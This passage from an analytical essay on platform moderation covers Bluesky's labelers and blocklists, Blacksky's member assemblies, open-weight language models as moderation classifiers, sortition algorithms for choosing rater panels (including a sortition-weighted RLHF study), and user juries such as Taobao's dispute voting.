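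Labelers are also hard to keep going. *Last Month in Bluesky* (2024) reported that the two biggest moderation labelers, including Aegis, closed in June 2024, only months after Bluesky opened the system. Newbold expects moderation services to be the hardest part of the network to sustain, "in both human and financial terms". Bluesky set aside $10,000 for grants to labelers, which is very little for work that large platforms pay whole departments to do. By 2025 it had stopped taking applications.

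Bluesky's custom feeds, which outsiders also run, have similar problems. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) found that volunteers maintain them and that the median feed has three subscribers. Posts in feeds with active creators received more interactions, so upkeep seems to help. But creators may also stay active because their feeds are popular.

Newbold proposes that commercial apps support the labelers, since apps can sell advertising or take payments and have a brand to protect. That might keep labelers running, but a labeler that depends on one app for its income is less independent of that app, and independence was a large part of the case for middleware.

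### Language models as cheap labelers

Language models could reduce the cost. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four proprietary models and three open-weight ones, which anyone can download and which each fit on a single consumer graphics card. They collected posts that Bluesky's moderators had labelled rude, intolerant or threatening, along with unlabelled posts. They gave each model Bluesky's one-sentence definition of the label and asked whether the post fit it, yes or no.

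The open-weight models caught 81% to 97% of the offending posts and passed 91% to 100% of the rest. The proprietary models' ranges were similar, at 72% to 98% and 93% to 99%. On rudeness, the seven models agreed with Bluesky's decisions on 84% to 91% of the posts, about as often as the human reviewers agreed with each other (83% to 92%). A volunteer could therefore run a labeler at home with an open-weight model, without sending anybody's posts to an AI company.

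But an ordinary feed is harder to classify than this test, because Chou's team left out replies. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) found that 96% of the posts Bluesky labels as rude are replies. Whether a reply is rude often depends on the post above it and on how well the two people know each other.

The test set also contained far more rude posts than a feed would. Suppose that one post in a hundred is rude, and that a model catches 97% of the rude posts and passes 96% of the others. Both rates are near the top of the range for rudeness on posts where the human reviewers were unanimous. Out of 10,000 posts, the model would flag 97 rude ones and 396 harmless ones, so about four out of five flags would be wrong. That error rate may be tolerable if the label only triggers a warning, but it makes the label a poor basis for hiding posts.

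### The work of choosing settings

Personal controls can help a lot in principle, as the personal thresholds in Kumar's study did. But the researchers calculated those thresholds from the raters' own scores. A real user has to find the right setting by trial and error, and can't learn from the posts that a strict filter hides.

Singh's team sorted posts labelled by Bluesky into groups with similar content and found that many labels overlapped, which they warn could confuse users. Someone who hides "intolerant" posts but allows "rude" ones may not be able to predict which insults will get through. The number of settings also grows quickly, since five labelers with ten labels each would give a user fifty decisions.

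Bluesky's public records show how much people use blocking, a simpler control than choosing a moderation service. Among the 34 million accounts that Sokoto's team studied, 12.6% had ever blocked anyone individually. A small minority did most of the blocking, and one account had blocked nearly two million others. We can't tell from the records whether everyone else was content, unaware of the control or inactive.

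Users can delegate the work by subscribing to a blocklist, a list of accounts to block that someone else maintains. Blocklists are the closest public equivalent to labeler subscriptions. They are convenient, but subscribers give up some control over whom they block, because they automatically block every account the owner adds. The 100 most popular lists belong to just 79 people and account for 66.3% of subscribers. These owners, whom nobody appointed, influence what hundreds of thousands of people see, even though the system was designed to avoid having one powerful moderator. Nearly a third of the accounts on blocklists had never posted anything, yet some of them were on lists meant to stop spam.

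### Blacksky and its People's Assembly

A community can share the work of moderation and decide its rules together. Blacksky provides feeds, account hosting and moderation for Black users on the same protocol as Bluesky, and anyone can subscribe to its labeler, whichever app they use. Its labels cover harms that a general service may have no category for, including anti-Black harassment, misogynoir (racism and sexism directed at Black women) and manipulated media that misrepresent Black people. *Building a Culture of (Digital) Safety* (Lauwerends, 2026) reports that Blacksky added a label for digital blackface, which covers non-Black people posing as Black online. Members vote on new labels.

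According to Blacksky's documentation, its feeds still automatically drop anything that Bluesky's AI-based labeler has tagged, and its own moderators then review what users report. Blacksky could therefore inherit the errors it exists to correct, since one of its engineers says that mainstream systems routinely misclassify Black cultural expression as toxic. The risk is probably smaller than it sounds, because people seem to make the judgements about tone. Singh's team found that Bluesky labels sexual and graphic content within seconds but takes a median of 8.4 days to label a post as rude.

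Blacksky makes collective decisions through an online tool called the People's Assembly. Whoever opens an assembly writes statements for members to vote on and can let voters add their own (Coghill, 2026, *What Happens When You Have a Choice?*). An early assembly shaped the community guidelines, which Blacksky (2025) credits to the input of 645 members. Under those guidelines, only Black people may post on Blacksky, and white supremacist content or pretending to be Black leads to a permanent ban without appeal.

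In early 2026 the Assembly took up a harder question. Members had asked for posts that only Blacksky users could see. Bluesky's moderators would have no access to them, so Blacksky would have to moderate them alone. *Moderation on Blacksky-Only Posts*, the team's proposal, offered members three options:

- Software would screen images and videos for violations, with human moderators checking its work. The team planned to test existing open-source models on about 100,000 uploads, roughly a month's worth.
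- Volunteer "peer moderators" would label posts directly. When one of them reported a post, the reason they gave would immediately become its label, and staff would check a random sample each week.
- A hybrid would use both.

The team estimated that the second option would need ten to fifteen volunteers. At 100,000 items a month, each volunteer would have to handle between 220 and 330 a day, some of them traumatic to look at. The team understandably favoured automation, and told members so before they voted.

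The hybrid won, and Blacksky describes the result as a consensus, without giving the turnout or vote count. By September 2026 the private posts had launched and the team had built software to enforce the guidelines, according to the abstract of *Who Moderates?* (MIT Media Lab, 2026), a talk by the same engineer.

The vote decided less than it seems to have. The proposal had already said that both other options would combine people with software, so a vote for the hybrid left open how much the software would decide and how confident it had to be before acting. The Assembly's formal powers are also limited. The guidelines promise only that major changes will be "discussed" there. Before a later assembly on whether Blacksky's developers should use AI coding tools, the team said responses would help it "gauge community sentiment". That assembly was open only to people who had accounts on Blacksky's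 servers, used its feeds or contributed to the company. The team follows the Assembly by choice, although a community platform that ignored its members could lose them quickly.

It is also hard to say how representative the participants are. In an exchange on New Public, a newsletter about online communities, Blacksky said that its figure of two million users combines subscribers to its feeds and its moderation service. Many of them may be casual readers, and some may be counted twice. Even so, the 645 people who helped write the guidelines were a very small, self-selected part of the audience.

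When a community chooses its moderation service, some members can again be outvoted. Chance and colleagues found that people who share an identity can disagree sharply about the same words. A subscriber who dislikes one of Blacksky's labels can set it to "ignore". On the private posts, a member who disagrees with a removal can appeal, but can't opt out of the rules.

Blacksky's experience shows that leaving can be possible in practice, though few communities could have done what it did. Bluesky had banned a Blacksky member known as Link, and no labeler could reverse the ban. Blacksky restored the account after a single developer, using AI coding tools, set up a separate AppView, a large piece of infrastructure that would normally need a much bigger team.

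### Most people keep the default

Only 2.52% of Bluesky's users subscribed to any blocklist, and labelers require a similar deliberate step. Nearly everyone else relies on Bluesky's own judgement. When Singh and colleagues checked 1,000 of the posts Bluesky had labelled, they agreed with 83.7% of the labels. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, however, Bluesky had labelled only 22.2% of those the researchers considered harmful. Others might judge harm differently, but users who never change their settings evidently see much that other people would want to filter.

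Defenders of user choice can answer that every system needs a default, and that the possibility of losing users deters the company from abusing it. The second point is weak on Bluesky, because labelers run on top of the company's service. A user who adds one hasn't left the default, so the company faces pressure only when people switch apps.

A better answer is to let communities set defaults for their own members. *Bluesky Report* describes plans for a Blacksky app with Blacksky's labeler already switched on. People who join a community then get its moderation without having to configure anything.

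### Abuse that other people can still read

A private filter can spare someone from reading insults in their replies, but it doesn't help if their home address is circulating or their colleagues are reading a false rumour about them, because that harm comes from what other people see. The raters in Kumar's study seem to have felt this, since they usually wanted the comments they disliked removed for everyone.

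If enough people filtered out an abusive account, it might lose its audience. Sokoto's team looked for this effect and found that accounts on blocklists didn't become less popular or less active. Some became more popular and more toxic. The researchers adjusted for differences between accounts, but this wasn't an experiment, and people often add accounts to blocklists just as those accounts become notorious, which would raise their popularity anyway. Still, the study offers little evidence that filtering by some users protects the rest.

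Labels can also make people targets. In *Private school labeler on Bluesky*, Willison describes a labeler that tags people with the private school they attended, including those who went on scholarships. Some of them objected. Willison saw opportunities for abuse, but thought the labeler wasn't hugely different from a separate web page listing the same facts, since only subscribers see the tags. That reasonably answers the complaint that the tags are forced on everyone, but the people tagged still have no setting that removes a tag from other people's screens.

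### Separate filters and a shared public

If everyone filters out their opponents, people may stop encountering the same arguments, or even the same facts. On Bluesky, six of the 15 blocklists with the most subscribers target political or ideological groups, with titles such as "MAGA" and "Far right accounts". Together, these six have about 722,000 subscriptions.

Sokoto and colleagues nevertheless found that blocking had little effect on who follows whom. Individual blocks cut across only 0.7% of existing follow relationships. This is reassuring about friendships and working contacts, but people seldom follow the accounts they would want to block. A count of follows also can't measure chance encounters with strangers' posts, which are the concern here.

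Someone who can't filter out hostile strangers may leave the platform and then see no one's arguments there. For members of a group that faces constant harassment, filtered discussion may be the only kind they can take part in.

### Rules that nobody can switch off

Even strong supporters of user choice don't want it to cover everything. Bluesky scans its infrastructure for child sexual abuse material whatever its users' settings. Newbold sets out a ladder of measures in which more serious harm calls for a measure that is harder to avoid. Applied to images, it looks roughly like this:

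| Image | Measure | What a user who still wants to see it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic or disturbing | A label | Click through, or change the setting |
| More offensive or intolerant | A takedown label that the app always obeys | Switch to another app |
| More harmful, but legal | The AppView blocks it for every app it serves | Find an app that uses a different AppView |
| Illegal in some countries | Providers block it in those countries | View it from elsewhere |
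| Extreme abuse | All infrastructure blocks the file | Nothing, as far as possible |

The ladder makes rules progressively harder to escape instead of drawing a sharp line between optional and compulsory ones. It works only if somebody puts each kind of content on the right step, and governments sometimes decide what goes on the compulsory steps. Bluesky runs separate labelers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with national demands. They apply by default to people connecting from those countries, who have no setting to turn them off. Singh's team found that the labelers had issued very few labels: 68 for Germany, 31 for Turkey, 16 for Brazil and none for the other two. But 25 of Turkey's 31 labels hid whole accounts, which is severe when users have no choice.

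Legal duties also create a practical problem, because a small labeler or app can't afford to answer removal demands from courts and regulators around the world. Keller and colleagues suggest centralising some of that work, so that small services could build on a shared collection of presumptively legal posts and compete on everything else. This would make it much cheaper to start a service, but it would also give considerable power to whoever maintains the collection, because a lawful post left out by mistake would be missing from every service that relied on it.

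Limits can also be nested, with each level free to make some choices within the rules of the level above. Blacksky lets smaller communities on its infrastructure choose their own members and write their own posting rules, provided they deal promptly with reports and don't promote hate speech.

Jonathan Bellack argued in June 2025, in a piece listed by the Berkman Klein Center, that trust and safety at Bluesky is too important to leave to the company, and that it should develop its guidelines, the outermost rules, through a democratic process. An open vote among 40 million users would probably have the same problem as Blacksky's assemblies, on a much larger scale, because the few who took part would decide for everyone else.

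## Judges drawn by lot

An open vote leaves the decision to whoever turns up. A lottery also gives it to a few people, but they don't select themselves and nobody else picks them. For a classifier, this would mean drawing raters at random from some population and training or steering it to follow their judgements.

Sortition is selection by lottery. Athens filled most of its public offices this way in the fifth century BCE, drawing from citizens who volunteered. Governments now use it for citizens' assemblies, in which a group of ordinary people studies a question, hears from experts and recommends a policy. In Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*, the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia describes an Irish assembly of 99 people that recommended legalising abortion. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. Another assembly,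 in Canada, looked for ways to reduce hate speech and fake news.

### The case for a lottery

Ideally, every member of the population has the same chance of a seat, which *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) calls a uniform lottery. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) cites a political theorist who considers this equality the strongest moral argument for selection by lot.

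A big enough random sample also resembles the population in every respect, including traits that no one thought to measure. An operator who composes a jury can balance only the traits on the form. (Resemblance has a drawback for small groups. A group that makes up 3% of the population gets about 3% of the seats, however often abusers target it.)

Finally, a lottery is hard to capture. A company, party or government that wants favourable verdicts can lobby whoever appoints the judges, or campaign if they are elected, but it has no comparable way to influence a random draw.

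### Representation or a guard against corruption

Most of today's advocates of choosing people by lot see it as a means of representation, because a random group should think much as the public would. Bagg argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that representation was rarely the main purpose historically. Athens and the late medieval Italian republics used lotteries largely to stop any faction from controlling public offices.

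Bagg thinks the older purpose is the better one. Powerful interests can't influence who gets a seat, and people who serve for a few days have no career for anyone to threaten or advance. They also lack the shared blind spots of professional politicians. None of this requires the panel to mirror the population, since a trial jury is hard to rig even though it is far too small to be representative.

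The two views give randomly chosen citizens different tasks. Bagg opposes letting them write laws, because they would need long training and whoever trained them could steer them. Bagg would instead have them answer narrow yes-or-no questions, under a standard fixed in advance, after hearing advocates for both sides. Bagg doesn't discuss classifiers, but the distinction fits them well. Writing a platform's hate speech policy is like writing a law, while deciding whether one post breaks the policy is like serving on a jury.

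Rating toxicity falls somewhere in between. The question is short, but raters like those in Kumar's study had no standard to apply and gave their own opinions. This makes the argument from representation stronger, since a verdict based on opinion can hardly represent the public if the raters don't resemble it. Size is also less of a problem than in politics. Bagg points out that a fully representative body would need thousands of members, too many for a proper discussion, but raters who label posts separately don't need to hold one.

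A platform that draws its raters fairly by lot can still influence them by how it words the question and which posts it shows them.

### Why a plain draw among volunteers fails

Organisers can't force people to serve, so they invite a random sample of the population and select from those who accept. Climate Assembly UK, which Parliament commissioned in 2019, invited 30,000 households and got 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats. According to Scientific American, 63% of the volunteers had the highest level of education, compared with 27% of the public. Choosing at random from the volunteers would have given this group about 69 seats, instead of the 30 that match its share of the public.

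Organisers therefore set quotas, which are minimum and maximum numbers of seats for each category. Suppose half of a population has a degree, but eight of the ten volunteers for a panel of four have one. The quotas require two people with degrees and two without.

| | Plain draw | Draw with quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for each of the 8 with degrees | 4/10 = 0.4 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Chance for each of the 2 without | 4/10 = 0.4 | 2/2 = 1.0 |
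| Average number of seats for people without degrees | 0.8 | 2 |

The plain draw gives every volunteer the same chance of being picked, but a third of the time it produces a panel of four graduates. The quotas set the panel's make-up by giving some volunteers four times the chance of others.

This looks less unfair when you consider the whole population. Both groups are the same size and got the same number of invitations, so people with degrees must have been four times as likely to volunteer. Once you combine the chance of volunteering with the chance of a volunteer being selected, people in both groups had the same chance of joining the panel. But quotas can't make the two people without degrees typical of those who didn't volunteer. Both were also certain to be selected, so half of the panel wasn't chosen at random.

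### How LEXIMIN sets the chances

Quotas alone don't determine each person's chance of being chosen. In the example, the organisers could seat the same two graduates every time and give the other six no chance, without breaking a quota.

The software that organisers used before 2020 had a milder form of this problem. It filled seats one at a time, picking at random from whichever group seemed most urgently needed. It usually found a valid panel, but it didn't control each volunteer's chance of selection. When Procaccia and colleagues simulated the selection for Climate Assembly UK, some volunteers had a chance below 0.03%, although the same quotas allowed everyone at least 2.6%. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) found, in a simulated population, that this approach selected too few people who belonged to several groups that seldom volunteer, whose views a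 panel is most likely to lack.

LEXIMIN, the algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues developed, assigns a probability to whole panels instead of filling individual seats. Volunteer *i*'s inclusion probability is the total probability of the valid panels that contain them:

π*ᵢ* = Σ Pr(*S*), taken over all valid panels *S* that include *i*.

LEXIMIN chooses the panel probabilities that make the smallest π*ᵢ* as large as possible. Among the lotteries that achieve this, it makes the next smallest as large as possible, and so on. In the example, eight graduates share two seats, so the smallest chance can't exceed 2/8, and LEXIMIN gives each graduate a chance of 2/8.

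A real pool has far too many possible panels to list. LEXIMIN starts with a few, finds the fairest lottery over them, adds the panel that would improve the lottery most, and repeats this until no panel helps. In ten real pools, the lowest chance any volunteer had of being chosen was between 26% and 65% of what a plain draw would have given. With the older software, the lowest chance was close to zero in nine of the ten. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that runs such lotteries, had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels by June 2021.

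### People who misreport their traits

Volunteers usually report their own characteristics, and quotas give them a reason to lie. If one graduate in the example claims to have no degree, there appear to be three candidates for the two seats reserved for people without degrees. The liar's chance of selection rises from 0.25 to 0.67, while that of each person who really has no degree falls from 1.0 to 0.67. A moderation panel would be an attractive target, since an organised group could volunteer in large numbers with false profiles.

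Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain why LEXIMIN is especially vulnerable. It raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest, so anyone who guesses which rare combination of traits the panel needs can make sure of a seat. An alternative called Minimax keeps the highest chance as low as possible, which resists lying but often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan propose an objective called Goldilocks, which penalises both extremes. It minimises

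(highest chance / average chance) + γ × (average chance / lowest chance),

where γ sets how much the low chances matter relative to the high ones. In the example, with γ = 1, the value is 1.0/0.4 + 0.4/0.25 = 4.1. No lottery can do better there because the quotas leave no room. In most of the real pools they tested, Goldilocks nearly matched LEXIMIN on the lowest chance and Minimax on the highest.

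The same paper describes a safeguard against organisers who might cheat. Organisers can publish an anonymised list of, say, 1,000 panels and draw one in public. Volunteers can work out their own chance of selection by counting the panels that include them. Converting Goldilocks' results into such a list hardly changed the highest and lowest chances of selection.

### As random as the quotas allow

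LEXIMIN can reach its target in the example with only four panels. It could pair graduates 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, then add the two people without degrees to each pair. Everyone gets the right chance of being chosen, but graduates 1 and 3 can never serve together. Real lotteries of this type use only a tiny fraction of the valid panels, and the software's internal details determine which ones.

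de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, aim for the most random lottery that the quotas permit. Their rule is easy to explain to the public: draw a panel from the volunteers, check it against the quotas and start again if it fails. In the example, 28 of the 210 possible groups of four pass, so it would take seven or eight attempts on average. With real quotas it would take far too long, so their algorithm gets the same result by counting valid panels. It handled 78 of the 86 real pools they tried.

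These panels contained more varied combinations of traits than LEXIMIN's. When de Azevedo and Gölz removed one category of quota, such as age, their panels were more likely to meet it anyway, whereas sometimes none of the panels in LEXIMIN's small set did. They proved that their method is as resistant to lying as any can be, under certain assumptions about the pool. However, it gives volunteers less equal chances of selection. Across 47 pools, the least likely volunteer's chance averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under LEXIMIN. A second algorithm is designed to keep LEXIMIN's chances and randomise everything else, but it is slower and handled only 48 of the pools.

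In at least half of those 47 pools, somebody was practically certain of a seat whichever method the researchers used. Like the two people without degrees, these volunteers had traits that hardly anyone else in the pool shared, and a better algorithm can't make up for a shortage of volunteers.

People also drop out after selection, which can leave the remaining panel outside its quotas. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes a way to choose a panel that is likely to stay close to its quotas despite dropouts. A platform would probably need a similar method, since raters can stop halfway through the work.

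### A language model trained on a drawn panel

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used LEXIMIN to choose the people whose preferences train a language model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically relies on raters who compare two answers to the same prompt. The researchers used a related method, direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on these comparisons without building a separate scoring model.

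Let *Lᵢ* be the average training loss on rater *i*'s comparisons, which measures how badly the model fits that person's preferences. Taking an average for each rater stops people who made many comparisons from counting more. The Hard Panel scheme draws one panel *S* of *k* raters, ignores everyone else and minimises

*L*(hard) = (1/*k*) Σ *Lᵢ*, summed over the raters in *S*.

The Soft Panel scheme keeps all the raters and weights each by their inclusion probability:

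*L*(soft) = (1/*k*) Σ π*ᵢLᵢ*, summed over the whole pool.

The soft objective is the average of the hard objective over all possible draws. Rater *i* contributes *Lᵢ*/*k* to the hard objective if selected, and nothing otherwise. The lottery selects rater *i* with probability π*ᵢ*, so their average contribution is π*ᵢLᵢ*/*k*. The soft objective is the sum of these averages over all raters. In the example, the eight graduates would each have a weight of 0.25 and the other two a weight of 1.0, so each group would have half of the total weight, matching its half of the seats on every panel.

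The data came from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people scored competing answers from language models. Unlike most such datasets, it records the raters' demographics. Its 1,394 raters supplied 57,750 comparisons. The quotas matched US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. With a 10% tolerance around each target, the largest possible panel had 145 people, who supplied 5,737 comparisons. As baselines, the researchers trained one model on the full pool and another on the 230 raters labelled in PRISM as a representative US sample.

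All the models started from versions of Meta's Llama with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to chat. The researchers scored them using a 75-clause constitution, a set of rules for AI behaviour that about 1,000 US adults helped write. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and then, as the model judge, ranked the competing answers to each question five times with the order shuffled.

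At 8 billion parameters, the Hard Panel model beat the full-pool model in 61.8% of comparisons, and the Soft Panel model beat it in 52.0%. A result of 50% would mean no difference. The Hard Panel model also beat the model trained on PRISM's representative sample in 57.6% of comparisons. The ranking was the same at all three model sizes, and the gap between the Soft Panel and the full pool grew with model size.

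### One panel against the average of all panels

The Hard Panel did much better than the Soft Panel even though both give demographic groups roughly the same influence, so something else probably explains most of its advantage. One possible cause is luck, since Sana and colleagues drew only one panel, and those 145 people may have had preferences unusually close to the constitution. Their confidence interval of 0.602 to 0.634 doesn't account for this, because they computed it by resampling the model judge's rankings, not by drawing new panels.

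The Hard Panel model may also have ranked first because it saw each comparison more often. Every model had the same number of training steps, so the Hard Panel model saw each comparison about 20 times and the full-pool model saw each one twice. The researchers retrained the Hard Panel model for fewer steps, so that its parameters changed about as much as the full-pool model's. It again ranked first, by a slightly smaller margin, but it still saw each comparison about 12 times. Training on several drawn panels, and on several groups of 145 raters chosen without quotas, would help separate these explanations.

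The Soft Panel's 52.0% is the better indication of the effect of demographic balance, which is small. That figure also reflects a difference in weighting, because the Soft Panel gave prolific raters no extra influence, while the full-pool model counted every comparison equally. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a later version of the paper, adds a second dataset and describes the benefit as "useful but dataset-dependent". The Soft Panel was more competitive when the Hard Panel would have discarded much better data.

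The panel was also less American than you would expect from its quotas. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. A retired British Catholic could count toward the quotas for retired people and Catholics, but might not share American views on what an AI should say. The model judge is another weakness, because although its five rankings agreed well with each other, the researchers didn't compare them with human rankings.

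### From chat models to classifiers

These were small models that answered questions, so any conclusion about moderation classifiers is an inference. The training method should transfer easily. A builder could draw a panel from the raters in Kumar's dataset, or weight all of them by inclusion probability, and train on their toxicity scores.

Despite this link, the two schemes can reach different verdicts. Suppose that three of the eight graduates and one of the two people without degrees call a comment toxic, and that a comment counts as toxic if at least half of the panel objects. The soft weights give (3 × 0.25 + 1 × 1.0)/4 = 0.44, so the comment stays up. But every real panel includes the objector without a degree, so it needs only one objecting graduate to reach half. Of the 28 possible panels, 18 include at least one, so most panels would remove the comment.

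In preliminary tests with PRISM data and simulated raters, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found that the jury's composition and the voting rule could both change outcomes substantially, especially when the jurors' preferences varied. A platform that drew its raters fairly but chose the voting rule after seeing the results would undo much of the protection the lottery was meant to give.

### What makes people feel represented

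Someone has to decide which traits get quotas. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) studied which traits matter to the public. They showed people in the UK pairs of invented assembly members and asked which one would represent them better. The profiles listed gender, age, ethnicity, disability, education, region and type of area, along with political party, concern about climate change or both. Because the researchers randomised the profiles, they could measure how much a mismatch with the respondent on each trait reduced a member's chance of being preferred.

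In the first survey, 1,151 people judged candidates for a general assembly and for one on climate change. Party mattered most for the general assembly. For the climate assembly, where the profiles didn't show party, concern about climate change mattered most. In a second survey, 576 people saw profiles of climate-assembly candidates that included both traits, and party mattered most, followed by climate concern. Demographic traits also had some influence. Respondents aged 16 to 29 were about 21 percentage points less likely to choose a general-assembly candidate from a different age group.

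Kalayci's team then tested whether demographic quotas would balance opinions indirectly. They drew 250 panels of 40 people from the first survey's respondents under each of four sets of rules and measured how far each panel's climate views differed from those of all respondents.

| Rules for the draw | Average error | Seats out of 40 that would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| No quotas | 0.094 | 3.8 |
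| Demographic quotas | 0.095 | 3.8 |
| Demographic and party quotas | 0.091 | 3.6 |
| Quotas for climate concern as well | 0.035 | 1.4 |

Demographic quotas were no better than a plain draw, and party quotas barely helped, although party and climate concern are related. Only a quota for the opinion itself made much difference. The same may hold for toxicity, since demographics were only weakly linked to individual ratings in the jury-learning tests. If so, a panel that matches the population on age, race and gender could still have far too many people who want offensive posts removed, or far too few.

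A platform could set a quota for views on free expression, as Climate Assembly UK did for views on climate change. But people can fake their opinions more easily than their age or region, so the quotas that most improve representation may also be the easiest to manipulate.

Some respondents disliked the whole approach. One wrote that matching people by background means "You end up stereotyping to try and get that result, which is grim." When the second survey asked what else would help, the most common suggestions were about how people take part in discussion, such as listening and keeping an open mind, which no quota covers. The study is also a limited guide to moderation because it asked about invented individuals, not whole panels, and because feeling represented by someone is different from accepting their decision to delete a post.

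### What users could still choose

A lottery seems to take away the choice that labelers and jury learning offer. A user who finds the panel too strict can't replace its members and has no more say over the next draw than anyone else.

Users could still choose the population and the quotas, though not the individual judges. A parents' forum could draw its panel from its own members, and a national newspaper could draw from the country's adults. On Bluesky, several labelers could each follow a panel from a different population, and users could subscribe to the one they preferred. The later version of Sana's paper supports a similar "population-specific" approach, in which the developer states which public a system is meant to serve.

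Whoever chooses the quotas has power over the panel's verdicts. If the panel in the example had three seats for graduates and one for people without degrees, the graduates' share of the vote would rise from a half to three quarters. An operator could therefore tune the quotas as Saanvi tuned her jury, unless the community fixed them before anyone saw a verdict. De Azevedo and Gölz add that in a maximally random lottery the quotas determine every panel's probability, so critics need to examine only the quotas and the pool. Fixed quotas and a random draw would also come closer to meeting Coyne's conditions for giving raters authority.

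The community would still have to agree on the quotas, perhaps through another vote with low turnout, but this would be one occasional decision instead of dozens of personal settings.

Users would still lose the ability to pick judges who agree with them. With a private filter, they would get little in return. But for shared removal, this is the main advantage of drawing judges by lot, because people whose posts are removed may find the decision easier to accept if their opponents could not choose the judges.

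## Juries of users compared with panels of experts

Before a lottery can select jurors, someone has to decide who is eligible. A platform could draw jurors from its ordinary users, or it could appoint experts without a lottery. Meta refers some of its hardest decisions about posts to its Oversight Board, a body of outside experts, while several Chinese companies have let users vote on millions of disputes. Researchers have compared the perceived legitimacy of the two arrangements, meaning how far people accept a decision-maker's authority, including when they dislike the decision.

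### What users know and what experts know

Users know how people in their community talk. A regular on a football forum can tell whether an insult is a running joke, which a lawyer who has never visited the forum probably can't. Users are also independent of the company that runs the platform. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, liken them to criminal jurors, who act as an independent check on the government. Someone who votes on a few posts has little reason to protect the company's revenue or political connections.

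Experts know the rules and the subject. An epidemiologist can recognise a false claim about a vaccine that would fool most users, and a human rights lawyer knows how courts have handled similar conflicts over speech. A standing panel can also publish its reasons and follow them in later cases. *The Role of Quasi Judicial Oversight* (Chu, 2026) compares Meta's Oversight Board with the European Union's Digital Services Act. Both are meant to make platforms more accountable and give users better ways to challenge decisions, though they work very differently.

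Experts are less independent than they look if the platform picks and pays them. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, note that American platforms may have closer ties to English-speaking fact-checkers, which leaves misinformation in other languages less well policed. Experts' professions also affect how they see the job. According to Pan's team, the lawyers and judges on the Oversight Board treated their work as a kind of judicial review and set tight limits on their own powers. The board could recommend changes to Facebook's policies but couldn't enact them.

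Whether users or experts are the better judges depends on the question. What a forum's members think has no bearing on whether a vaccine claim is false, but it partly determines whether a joke is degrading. In Coyne's terms, the expert's verdict is evidence about a fact. The users' verdict is either evidence about their community's norms or an exercise of authority over their own space. Many posts are both misleading and insulting, so a platform can't always send a post to just one group.

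Neither group could review everything people post, but a classifier needs them to label only a sample.

### Fan and Zhang's digital jury

In 2020 Fan and Zhang proposed "digital juries" modelled on trial by jury. They divided the process into five stages, each of which leaves the platform with something to decide:

1. **Jury selection:** who can serve, and how many people sit on a case.
2. **Onboarding:** what jurors learn about the task before they start.
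3. **Case trial:** what jurors see of the post and the arguments about it.
4. **Consensus formation:** whether jurors discuss the case, and how their votes combine.
5. **Outcome enforcement:** whether the platform must carry out the verdict or can treat it as advice.

Jury learning gives the operator fine control over the first stage and replaces the next three with a prediction.

Fan and Zhang tested two jury designs with 82 jurors in groups of six. In the blind-voting version, each juror scored the post's toxicity and recommended an action without seeing the others' answers. In the deliberating version, jurors talked in a chatroom for at least four minutes before voting, with no upper limit, and could change their votes. Participants compared both designs with the usual arrangement, in which the platform announces its decision and the reason.

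Participants rated the juries higher than the usual arrangement on legitimacy, trust, equality, fairness and care, but not on efficacy. The usual arrangement was the least popular, and 55% ranked it last. Those who preferred it tended to say that it was quicker or that they trusted trained moderators and algorithms more. Deliberation scored higher than blind voting on care, perhaps because jurors in a chatroom can see the others taking trouble over the case. Participants disagreed about whether a jury's verdict should bind the platform.

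These respondents had just served as jurors, and people easily approve of a process that gives them a say. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of how the post's author, or the millions of users who never served on a jury, would feel about it.

### Taobao's volunteers

The best-studied juries in regular use settle disputes between buyers and sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. In a typical case, a buyer says the goods didn't match the description and wants a refund. By the end of 2018, more than 1.7 million people had cast over 100 million votes on 16 million cases, according to Kwan, Yang and Zhang in *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*.

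Volunteers must have had an account for over a year, have a good credit history and pass an exam for each category of case. Taobao sends them cases in random batches, which makes it hard for one party's friends to gather on the same jury. Jurors read both sides' evidence without learning who the parties are, and vote independently. The first side to reach a set number of votes wins. That number was originally 16, so a jury had between 16 and 31 members. Taobao cut it to seven in August 2017 and went back to 16 the following January.

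Under the seven-vote rule, half of all cases ended within 73 minutes. With 16 votes, the median time rose to 22 hours, still much less than the three or four days that Taobao's customer service usually takes.

Kwan's team analysed 618,329 Taobao disputes from June 2016 to February 2018, with 6.2 million votes from about 155,500 jurors. The median juror decided three cases, while the busiest tenth cast more than 90% of the votes. Half of all votes came from people who had already judged roughly 10,000 cases or more. So although Taobao's jurors are ordinary users, most of the votes come from very experienced volunteers, who resemble lay magistrates more than citizens summoned to court once in a lifetime.

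### Buyers who favour buyers

About 80% of the jurors were buyers, and sellers complained that this stacked the juries against them. Kwan's team tested for bias without needing to know who deserved to win each dispute, by comparing how buyers and sellers voted on the same case and adjusting for the jurors' age, gender, region and experience. Seller jurors were 4.07 percentage points more likely than buyer jurors to side with the seller. Just under 40% of all votes went to sellers, so this is a relative difference of about 10%.

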